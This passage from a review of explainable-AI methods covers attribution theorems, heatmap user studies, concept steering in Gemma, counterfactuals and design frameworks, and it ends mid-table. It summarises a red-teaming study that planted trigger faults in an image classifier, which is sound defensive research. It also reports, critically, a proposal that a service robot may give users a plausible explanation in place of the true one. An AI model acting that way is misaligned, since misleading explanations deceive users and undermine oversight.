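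Pixel flipping can't expose the problem, because removing head size lowers the model's accuracy from 100 to 84 percent, so methods that highlight it score well. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which SHAP, LRP and several other methods attributed importance to suppressors, but acknowledges that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate.

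Wilming and colleagues propose a minimal definition, under which an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method must meet this condition to be useful for checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries or deciding what to change in the world.

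The condition is too strict for inputs that matter only in combination. Consider the network that detects shrinkage on exactly one side of the brain, and suppose that shrinkage on the left only, the right only, both sides and neither side are equally common. Half the people with shrinkage on the left belong to the class, and so do half the people without it. The same is true of the right. Neither side alone is associated with the class, although together they determine it. Under the definition, both sides would be unimportant, even though *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists unknown interactions between genes among the things scientists hope to discover. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work.

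### Is it a mistake to highlight a suppressor?

The model uses head size, so an explanation that highlights it can be faithful. This is valuable to a hospital auditing the model. If a technician mistakenly records the patient's head size as average, the score falls from 1 to 0, and an explanation that gave head size zero relevance would hide that risk. But if the goal is to find markers of the disease, highlighting head size is a mistake.

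Whether the model uses head size depends on what "use" means. The score depends on the head size recorded in the file. But if the patient had grown up with a smaller head, the hippocampus would have been smaller too, and the score would be the same. Across the population, the score has no association with head size.

This matters when an input is a protected attribute such as sex. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a nonzero weight on sex doesn't show whether a hiring model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from some other measurement.

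The same paper describes three people with different needs. A regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician wants to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer wants a list of every feature the model uses in order to delete the rest. No single explanation can meet all three needs. The paper therefore proposes that researchers start with what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design and test a method. LIME, by contrast, was developed without a definition of which features it would be correct to highlight, so the method itself defines which features are important.

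A formal definition is useful because it lets researchers show that a method has failed. But the definition can be wrong, as in the case of one-sided shrinkage, and the paper concedes that no formal check can rule this out.

Confusing the model with the world is most dangerous when people act on an explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. The patient in the table would reach the border between the two diagnoses with a hippocampus half a unit larger and a head half a unit smaller. Neither change would treat the disease, because the shrinkage of the hippocampus is an effect of the disease and head size is unrelated to it.

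### Tests with a known answer

Some benchmarks go further than the panda experiment and try to control where all the information about the right answer is.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used questions about objects in synthetic scenes, so they knew which objects a heatmap should highlight. Samek says in BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations* that LRP, which he helped develop, was among the best of the eleven methods they compared.

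LRP did much worse on brain scans. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained networks on scans of about 45,000 people to predict measurements of individual brain structures, such as the volume of the hippocampus. Because brain structures vary together, a network might estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the fluid-filled spaces nearby. To prevent this, the team subtracted the part of each measurement that was predictable from other structures. When they blanked out the hippocampus and trained a network on what remained, the share of variance it explained fell from 72 percent to 4 percent.

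A heatmap counted as a hit if the right structure was among its three most relevant regions. It counted as a false alarm if some place more than two centimeters from the structure had more relevance than 99 percent of the area within that distance. The ranges for LRP cover four sets of rules, and the GradCAM results are for its usual setting.

| Measurement | Hits: SmoothGrad | Hits: GradCAM | False alarms: SmoothGrad | False alarms: LRP |
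|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of hippocampus | 99% | 6% | 0% | 41–72% |
| Volume of caudate | 100% | 84% | 0% | 29–59% |
| Brightness of putamen | 99% | 0% | 1% | 26–48% |
| Thickness of postcentral gyrus | 100% | 14% | 22% | 63–86% |
| Thickness of short insular gyrus | 99% | 0% | 4% | 86–99% |

On ordinary photographs, LRP and GradCAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suspect that researchers tuned LRP's rules to outline objects with sharp edges, which are a poor guide to subtle differences in brain tissue. Gradient × input, the simplest version of LRP, did well on the scans, and they do not reject LRP in general.

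Siegel and colleagues treat relevance far from the target as an error by the method, but their evidence doesn't fully justify this. Blanking out the hippocampus shows that the network needs it, but not that the network uses nothing else. In the head-size example, a model without x₁ could also only guess, even though the best model uses both inputs. Subtracting what other structures predict also makes suppressors useful, because the network now has to determine whether a hippocampus is small for the brain it is in.

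Their supplement acknowledges this possibility and argues that explanations in medicine should prioritize regions directly related to the target. This makes sense for finding disease markers, but it makes the test a weaker measure of faithfulness to the network. But suppressors probably don't explain most of LRP's false alarms. Gradients respond to suppressors too, so if the networks had relied heavily on distant regions, SmoothGrad should also have highlighted them.

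The benchmarking platform *EXACT* (2024) includes a test with a similar ambiguity. The test adds artificial lesions to brain images and counts only the lesions as important, but a network can use the surrounding pixels to subtract the brain tissue from the lesion area. A method that faithfully highlighted those pixels would lose points.

### From the dataset to the disease

An explanation can ignore every suppressor and still be wrong about the world. The photographer's tag in the horse pictures was associated with horses, so it would satisfy Wilming and colleagues' definition, but the association was specific to one collection of photographs. If one hospital supplied most of the patients in a dataset and another most of the healthy people, differences between the hospitals' scanners could mislead a neurologist in the same way.

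It is therefore safest to draw conclusions about a disease from a model when the model predicts well for patients from other hospitals and the explanation accounts for how the inputs vary together. Even then, the explanation supports only the claim that a feature is associated with the disease. The feature may be a cause of the disease, an effect of it or a side effect of its treatment.

Researchers are trying to develop methods that can tell these apart. In *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026) generate realistic brain images from a causal structure that the user specifies, so the right answer is known. In their first test, existing methods for discovering causes had limited ability to reject spurious connections.

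### An archetype as a hypothesis about a disease

Activation maximization can lead to the same mistake as reading weights. With a penalty of 0.5‖x‖², the highest-scoring input for the model x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), which matches the model's weights and represents a small hippocampus in a large head. If the search instead uses an accurate model of the data, as Montavon and colleagues propose, it finds the most likely patient, (1, 0), which is the pattern.

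With real scans, the neurologist may not know how accurate her model of the data is, so she should treat an archetype as a hypothesis and test it by comparing patients with healthy people. In the example, patients have smaller hippocampi than healthy people, but their heads are no larger.

The comparison group is essential. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) examined a similar inference in brain scans of four people who had each viewed about 10,000 pictures. Methods for finding the brain regions that respond most strongly to a concept often selected regions that responded about as strongly to control images. This is only indirect evidence about archetypes of networks, but the same comparison with controls would work for both.

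### A network that resembles a brain

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used a network to draw an inference about the brain. They found that the similarities between pictures in the network resembled those in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which supports the idea that IT groups objects in a similar way. But half of their pictures showed faces and bodies. A system that detects faces and bodies might separate these pictures from the others much as a system that detects skin color would. To distinguish the two systems, we would need different pictures, such as blue faces and skin-colored furniture.

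Other researchers train decoders, models that use brain activity to predict what a person is seeing or doing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) argue that decoding can reveal whether a brain region contains certain information, in a form that other neurons might use. But they warn against treating a decoder as a model of how the brain processes information. In a vision experiment, the brain turns a picture into activity, and the decoder works in the opposite direction. A decoder's weights may also reflect noise it has to cancel.

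Experimenters can learn more if they control the brain activity themselves, for example by switching neurons on with light, and measure how behavior changes. Haufe and colleagues note that a forward model then has to describe the behavior instead of the brain activity.

### What neuroimaging researchers do now

Converting weights to patterns has become a common step in studies that use simpler models. MNE-Python, a software toolbox for analyzing brain recordings, includes the conversion, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it to compare brain regions. Other studies compute the covariance or correlation between each input and a model's predictions. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* does this for connections within the brain, and *Exploring the link between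 body physiology and cognition* does it for 317 bodily measurements, correcting for the number of tests. This calculation works with any model, including a deep network, but it would miss cases like one-sided shrinkage, where no input matters on its own.

Researchers who use deep networks rely mostly on heatmaps. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviewed about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers often chose methods without considering their caveats. Siegel and colleagues counted the methods in two earlier surveys of brain imaging and found that the two that had failed their tests were the most common. GradCAM and its relatives appeared 32 times, LRP eight times and SmoothGrad once.

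*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies and found that researchers had evaluated explanations by five properties. One was biological validity, which is whether an explanation agrees with what scientists already know about the brain. Checking this can catch obvious errors, but it favors familiar results. A misleading heatmap that happened to highlight the hippocampus would pass, while an accurate one that revealed an unknown marker, or a network's reliance on scanner differences, might fail. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends that researchers first try their methods on realistic simulations of data from their own field, in which they know which features carry the signal.

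## What happens when the technique does not fit the goal?

Many people get a heatmap because that is what their software offers. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that each technique answers a structurally different question, so only some techniques can resolve a given uncertainty. They offer an argument but no data. The evidence comes instead from a theorem about relevance scores and from experiments on whether explanations help with a particular task.

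### A share of the score is not a forecast

Suppose a network's score depends on one measurement, the amount of shrinkage x, between 0 and 1. The neurologist's patient has x = 0.5 and scores 5. She uses a healthy brain, x = 0, as the reference and computes a relevance score with integrated gradients or Shapley values. The table shows four networks she might be using. In each, the score's last trend continues past x = 0.5.

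| Network | Score from x = 0 to x = 0.5 | Relevance of shrinkage | Effect of slightly more shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises steadily from 0 to 5 | 5 | score rises |
| 2 | rises from 0 to 7 at x = 0.3, then falls to 5 | 5 | score falls |
| 3 | rises from 0 to 5 at x = 0.3, then stays there | 5 | none |
| 4 | falls from 5 to 4 at x = 0.4, then rises to 5 | 0 | score rises |

She therefore can't tell from a relevance of 5 whether more shrinkage would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A relevance of 0 doesn't mean that the network ignores shrinkage either. Network 4 behaves exactly like network 1 near this patient.

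Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem applies generally to relevance methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property integrated gradients was built to have, though their definition also covers averages over several references. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

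Now suppose someone wants to know which of two behaviors, g₀ or g₁, the output follows when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. For example, g₀ might rise and g₁ might fall. Let F₀ be all the models that follow g₀ in this range and F₁ all those that follow g₁. The person sees only the relevance scores Φ(f) and uses some rule h, which gives the probability of answering "g₁". The theorem states that for every such rule

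$$\inf_{f\in F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big] \;+\; \inf_{f\in F_1} h(\Phi(f)) \;\le\; 1$$

The first term is the worst-case chance of recognizing g₀, and the second is the same for g₁. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value, with some references outside the range of interest. It also requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that behave one way near the input and another way farther off. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but models that are just weighted sums do not, and relevance scores give the right answer for them.

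The proof works much like the table. For any behavior near the patient and any relevance score, some network has both. Adding features doesn't change this, because a network may ignore them, and linearity then gives feature j the same score it would have if it were the only feature.

Despite the theorem, the scores still divide up the difference between the patient and the reference, as their inventors intended. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which reliably show whether the output responds to a small enough change. And because it concerns the worst case, the scores might be more reliable on ordinary networks than on the ones in the proof.

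Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The first task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which a rejected borrower might want to know. The second was to determine whether the output responded much to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because it involved individual pixels.

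### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then putting it to the model by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature changes by up to δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of input. They show that n random trials detect such a dependence with probability

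$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, each trial has a 40 percent chance of success, and five trials find the dependence 92 percent of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is affordable for most networks, but the same guarantee for a whole scan would be out of reach.

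The researchers who removed the photographer's tag from a horse picture were already using this approach. It worked because they knew from a heatmap what to remove. The method is much less useful to someone who doesn't know which feature to suspect.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell birds from dogs and gave them different faults. In one version, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the background, and 13 of 15 relevance methods gave heatmaps that clearly resembled a map of the background.

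In another version, one training label in ten was wrong. The team compared heatmaps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the right label and one with the wrong label. Their similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, so the heatmaps gave little sign of the error. The technique clearly doesn't fit the goal here, because a mislabeled dog still looks like a dog and a heatmap doesn't show the mistake in the training set.

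The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell each of several dog-breed classifiers. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the relevance method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound one. Participants rejected the classifier with mislabeled training data more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

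A follow-up compared three kinds of explanation on the same task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of pictures. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs, and tested these techniques:

- heatmaps
- concept activation, in which a user names a concept, such as "tag", and measures how much the class score depends on it
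- training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced an answer

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that ignored it. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not.

If the tag isn't in the picture, even a faithful heatmap can't highlight it. The team looked for indirect warning signs by comparing heatmaps of ordinary pictures from defective and sound networks, and concluded that there were none for the tag. Their numbers are less clear. For three of the four relevance methods, the similarity was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But someone with only one network would have nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

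Concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them. Similarly, training-point ranking required the user to choose a test picture that contained the cue.

In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a network, and some of them knew which cues to look for. Among those who didn't know, the median rating for defective networks was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Among those who did, the median was 2 with concept activation but still 3 with heatmaps or training-point ranking. Concept activation probably did best because it directly shows whether the network used a particular cue, which is what these people wanted to know.

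*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and finds, more encouragingly, that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. Whether heatmaps fail in this setting may therefore depend partly on how researchers compare them.

### Planted faults

An archetype in principle avoids this limitation, because a search for a high-scoring input could produce the tag even if no available picture contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 faults in an image classifier. One fault made it classify pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Others made it misclassify pictures with a small patch, such as a smiley face, or a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin.

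The team first tested 16 relevance methods on pictures that contained the patches. Most had trouble locating a patch better than a simple edge detector did.

Next, they used nine methods that generate inputs from scratch, without any examples of the fault. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best methods, people did much better than that, but no method led them to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles.

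Casper and colleagues conclude that generated inputs "do more with less" than heatmaps. This is plausible, but they scored the two differently. A program measured how well heatmaps matched the patch, while people interpreted the generated inputs. People might have recognized a patch from a heatmap that scored poorly. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults could be harder to find.

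### Knowing where to look

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps people predict what a network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six relevance methods this way with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures along with the network's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps.

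| Task | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the network relied on the background | 62% | 82% (GradCAM) |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75% | 85% (gradient) |
| Red foxes and kit foxes, where the network was often wrong | 60% | 60% (gradient) |

GradCAM significantly improved accuracy on the first task but not the second, and the reverse was true of gradients. No method helped with the foxes.

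Colin and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the fox heatmaps highlighted regions that looked very similar in the two species. These heatmaps were no more complicated than the others, as measured by how well a program could compress them, and no less faithful, as measured by pixel flipping. Across the first two tasks, some of the most faithful methods helped people least.

This suggests that people knew which part of the image the network relied on but not what it detected there. A heatmap can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or color matters.

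This account fits the data, but the study had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The study also didn't test whether an explanation that supplies the missing information, such as a set of contrasting examples, would have helped.

### Wrong question, poor method or poor display?

All of these failures could have other causes. A technique might address the right question badly, or a study might present it in a way people can't understand. To find the cause, researchers have to change either the technique's fit to the goal, its quality or its presentation, and keep the other two the same.

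In part of their experiment, Casper and colleagues compared several methods with the same goal, which was to find an input with a high class score, and showed people the results in identical surveys. Describing the picture as the output of a small network gave some of the best results, while describing it as a sum of waves gave some of the worst. Since the goal and the display were the same, the difference must come from the method.

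Pictures made to activate units inside the network helped people less than pictures made to raise the class score. This supports the idea that the goal matters too, since someone looking for a trigger needs an input that raises the class score.

The best evidence that the question matters comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four GradCAM heatmaps, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. They had to choose the species the network had predicted and the correct species. When the network was wrong, they identified its prediction 54 percent of the time but the correct species only 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

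People answered both questions from the same heatmaps on the same screen, so neither the method nor the display can explain the gap. The heatmaps contained some information about what the network had decided but almost none about whether it was right. The gap was much smaller for photographs of everyday objects, where the figures were 36 and 30 percent. There was no gap for birds with heatmaps from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, and both figures were around 30 percent.

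People may take a heatmap as evidence that the network is right. When participants saw one prediction at a time with its GradCAM heatmap, they believed 72 percent of the correct predictions about birds and 67 percent of the incorrect ones. A doctor who hopes to catch a network's mistakes by looking at heatmaps could easily approve them.

The same project also compared heatmaps with prototypes. When the network was right, people picked the correct species 71 percent of the time with GradCAM heatmaps, 55 percent with ProtoPNet prototypes and 34 percent with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. This comparison is harder to interpret because each explanation came from a different network and had its own display. For example, the team shortened ProtoTree's explanation so that participants made only the last two decisions in the tree.

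*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) attributes some of the poor results to the display. It objects that the HIVE studies split the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, so people did not see the process the network follows. Kim and colleagues found another problem in the prototypes themselves, because people's ratings of how similar a prototype was to part of a picture had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). A better display might not help if people can't see the similarity the network relies on.

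### When counting words is enough

In similar comparisons on language models, simple methods often do surprisingly well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2 on two tasks. One was detecting whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was steering the model to work the concept into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. The tests used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model.

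For detection, the table shows the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model in plain words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
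| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with 144 labeled texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | not tested |
| Gradient × input | 0.25 | not tested |

A classifier based only on word counts detected concepts far better than an autoencoder feature chosen by its label. The test favored word counts because a language model had written the texts and tended to use telltale words.

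The probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder, which shows how much the task matters. Choosing autoencoder features with labeled texts made them much better at detection but no better at steering. Success at detection did not bring control in the case of the model that wrote insecure code either.

Gradient × input did worse than guessing, with a result of 0.25. Reversing its scores would have raised that to 0.75, so they did contain information about the concept. The problem may therefore be how the team turned relevance into a detector, rather than a poor fit between the goal and gradient methods, which normally show which words produced an output.

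The autoencoder's poor results also had a partly practical cause. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the existing labels, which a program had written, described the features poorly. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched the tags. They kept the best matches and tuned the intervention strength separately for each.

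On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, had scored 0.58 to 0.60 on that model. The task and the type of technique had not changed, so much of the earlier failure came from poor labels and poor choice of features.

The comparison still favors the autoencoder somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that their features matched well, while LoRA's score came from the original concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels and remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts, and they call steering with features "*controlled* damage". They see steering as useful mainly in research, where changing a feature can test whether its label is right.

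Neither study tested whether autoencoders help people understand how a model works. Prompting can be the better way to steer a model without explaining anything about it. The study of AI agents that Barez and colleagues describe comes closer to testing understanding, because its task was to predict a model's behavior. Transcripts alone were enough for that task, but they had an advantage because they are direct evidence about behavior. They might be much less useful for working out which of two algorithms the model runs.

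## How does the goal decide the technique?

People often want an explanation because they have to decide what to do next. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, including one who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. The tool's user can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a quick phone call may prevent one with a smaller cause. A designer can therefore choose an explanation technique by first working out what the user might do next, and then what they need to know to decide.

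### From a decision to a technique

1. State the decision that the explanation must support. "Should we use this classifier on scans from another hospital?" is a decision, while "we want to trust the classifier" is not.
2. Turn the decision into one question about the network, such as "Does the score depend on which scanner made the image?"
3. Fix the target and the contrast. The target is the number to explain, for example a class score, the difference between two class scores or the activation of one unit. The contrast is what to compare it with, such as the same brain in another scanner.
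4. Check what access you have to the network and how much time and computation you can spend.
5. Choose the cheapest technique that answers the question.
6. Apply a test that the explanation would fail if it were wrong.

Sometimes the second step shows that an explanation technique is unnecessary, because the question is about the disease rather than the network, or because a simple experiment could answer it.

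Access to the model limits which techniques can be used. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only its outputs, while integrated gradients and activation maximization normally need gradients. Mechanistic work needs the activations and the ability to change them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIME and KernelSHAP often take hundreds of runs of the model, that gradient methods need less computation, and that mechanistic methods often need the most.

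An overall ranking of techniques can't replace these steps. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations on several dimensions, and no technique scored highest on all of them. The paper concludes that the choice of technique should depend on the goal of the explanation.

### Can users choose for themselves?

Vlases and Morrison doubt that users can get from a question to a technique. They call this the selection problem and argue for it as follows:

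1. A model is a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation technique is a function that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation.
2. Different techniques may answer structurally different questions.
3. A user's uncertainty is specific at any moment. It consists of the input x, the output y and a gap φ in the user's understanding, which includes the reason for wanting to fill it. Together these form the user's state, ω = (x, y, φ).
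4. Only some of the available techniques E can therefore resolve the uncertainty. Call this subset E*(ω).
5. Users express uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional interfaces require them to select a technique ê.
6. Someone therefore has to translate the question into a technique. Usually this is the user, or a developer who fixed the choice in advance.
7. We can't assume that users have this skill.
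8. Their choice may therefore fall outside the adequate set, so that ê ∉ E*(ω).

Most of these steps are definitions or easy to accept, so the argument depends on the claim about skill. Vlases and Morrison support it partly by pointing out that researchers have had to compile lists matching questions to techniques. That shows that users need help, but not how often they choose wrongly. Vlases and Morrison themselves call for studies of whether users' choices are unreliable.

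They propose a router, a language model that takes a question in ordinary words, identifies its type and calls a suitable technique. They sketch a version for medical images with four techniques, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users who already know what they want can call a technique directly.

The router receives only the user's words, but which techniques are adequate also depends on why the user is asking. If one person asks "Why did you refuse my loan?" in order to reapply and another asks because they suspect discrimination, the router would choose the same technique for both. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the router could first prompt users for their goal, which would help if they can state one.

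They have not tested the router against letting users choose, and call this an immediate next step. The closest evidence is *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026). Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both a conversational assistant, which selected from 20 functions, and a dashboard, where they found the right view themselves. Both interfaces offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis for the same decision tree, which predicted heart disease.

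The assistant was easier to start with and made it clearer which patient an answer concerned. The dashboard showed information about the model and the patient side by side. All three interviewed participants wanted one tool that combined the assistant and the dashboard. Five people are too few to show which interface leads to better choices. As a safeguard, the assistant's language model never receives the results, so it cannot misreport them. Users also see which functions it called, so they can notice if it misinterpreted the question.

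Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested ways to help people read explanations rather than choose them. They asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals using a deliberately weakened model and plots of how it used each feature. Some could ask a language model about the plots, and others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model, but the two groups did equally well. The experiment could easily have missed a small difference between them, because it had so few participants and they made only modest use of the help.

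A fluent assistant may also make people too trusting. Kruschel and colleagues cite *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) as evidence that people accept recommendations too readily with both conversational interfaces and dashboards. The paper's initial hypothesis was that conversation would lead to more appropriate reliance.

### Lists of questions and audiences

The best-known list for matching questions to techniques is the question bank that Liao and colleagues published in 2020. Six of its nine categories concern the model's behavior: how it works overall, why it made this prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if the input changed, how to get a different prediction, and how to keep the current one. The other three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance.

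The interviews with designers produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fit the bank's categories. Of the other 46, 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, such as a request for a summary of an article. The bank therefore covers most of the questions these designers had heard, although the researchers did not interview the users themselves.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) developed a design procedure based on the question bank in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. Designers collect users' questions, group and rank them, work with engineers to match them to techniques, then build and evaluate a design. In a trial with a tool that predicts events such as unplanned hospital stays, nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions.

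The trial also shows how the wording of a question can mislead. One participant asked whether she could make an adjustment to a patient's care. The team classified this as a question about how to get a different prediction, for which their guide suggests counterfactuals. But she was asking about treatments: "what would specifically work for patients like mine". A counterfactual shows which changes would lower the predicted risk, but those changes may not help the patient. The procedure also has interviewers ask why someone wants to know and what a good answer would look like, which can help catch such misreadings.

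The word "how" can also mislead. For questions about how a model works, the guide suggests overall feature importance, or rules and decision trees that may only imitate the model's outputs. Such an imitation could not show whether a network counts shrunken sides of the brain or compares them. The guide does say that some questions need information from the model's internals.

Other frameworks start with the audience. Dhar and colleagues ask who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. They then sort techniques by whether they explain one case or many, whether they address behavior or mechanism, and what access and resources they require.

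Dhar and colleagues' worked example is a model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return to the hospital within 30 days. The explanation has to support "actionable interventions" by a clinician, and they choose SHAP. SHAP doesn't suit this goal, because a feature's share of the predicted risk does not show what changing that feature would do. In their own table of methods, they recommend counterfactuals for operators and list SHAP's category under developers and validators. They plan to make the SHAP values accessible with a bar chart, but that would not make the values a guide to treatment.

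In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) also organize explanations by audience, and add a level where a language model rephrases technical results for laypeople. They list questions much like those in the bank and agree that no technique suits every case. But knowing the audience isn't enough to determine the technique, since the same neurologist can ask about a patient, a class and a mechanism.

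In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), whose text appears to date from about 2018, Sheh and Monteath distinguish which attributes a system used from how it used them. The heatmaps that highlighted a fox's ears left people without the second kind of information, because they didn't show what about the ears mattered. Sheh and Monteath also separate explanations of how a model uses its input from explanations of how training produced the model.

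More questionably, Sheh and Monteath suggest that a service robot may give its user a plausible explanation instead of the true one, as long as it fits the behavior the user is likely to see. That could be harmless if the user only asks about the robot's route, but it would be dangerous if the user relied on the explanation in a new situation. Sheh and Monteath do require the true reasons for accident investigations and legal compliance.

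### Are three goals enough?

Several of these questions are not about a mechanism, an archetype or feature relevance. One is what would have changed the outcome. A program finds a counterfactual x′ for an input x by solving:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to}\quad \text{decision}(x') = \text{desired decision}$$

The distance d determines which changes count as small, so choosing it takes as much care as choosing the reference in integrated gradients. For images, the nearest input may differ only by invisible noise, which would teach the user little. Activation maximization also searches for an input, but it looks for one with a high score, whereas this search stays as close as possible to the individual case.

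Training-data attribution answers which examples taught the network a behavior. One family of methods uses gradients. If training takes a small step of size η on example z, the error ℓ on another input x changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell(x)\cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. If the product of the gradients is positive, learning from z reduced the error on x. A method called TracIn adds up these effects over the training run. This would suit a hospital that suspects mislabeled training scans. Barez and colleagues do not count such methods as mechanistic, because they ignore the network's internal computation. But they note that researchers increasingly combine the two, using mechanistic analysis to guess where a behavior came from and the training data to check.

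Concept-based explanations answer whether the network uses an idea that people already have, such as stripes. To build a concept activation vector, researchers collect inputs with and without the concept and train a simple classifier to separate their activations. This gives a direction v. The sensitivity of a class score f to the concept is then

$$\nabla_a f \cdot v$$

where a is the list of activations. A positive value means that moving the activations a little toward the concept raises the score. As with probes, it takes an intervention to show that the network actually uses the concept.

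A concept bottleneck model has a built-in list of concepts, but it is less accurate if the list leaves out something important. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information through, but people can't interpret that information.

Counterfactuals and training-data attribution have their own goals, so a practical guide needs to cover more than three goals. Concepts are better seen as a vocabulary for explanations, since one can ask how a network computes a concept, what a typical example of it looks like, or how much it contributed to a score. Concepts still get their own row below because they need different access and a different test.

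| Goal | Question | Techniques | Access | Test | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
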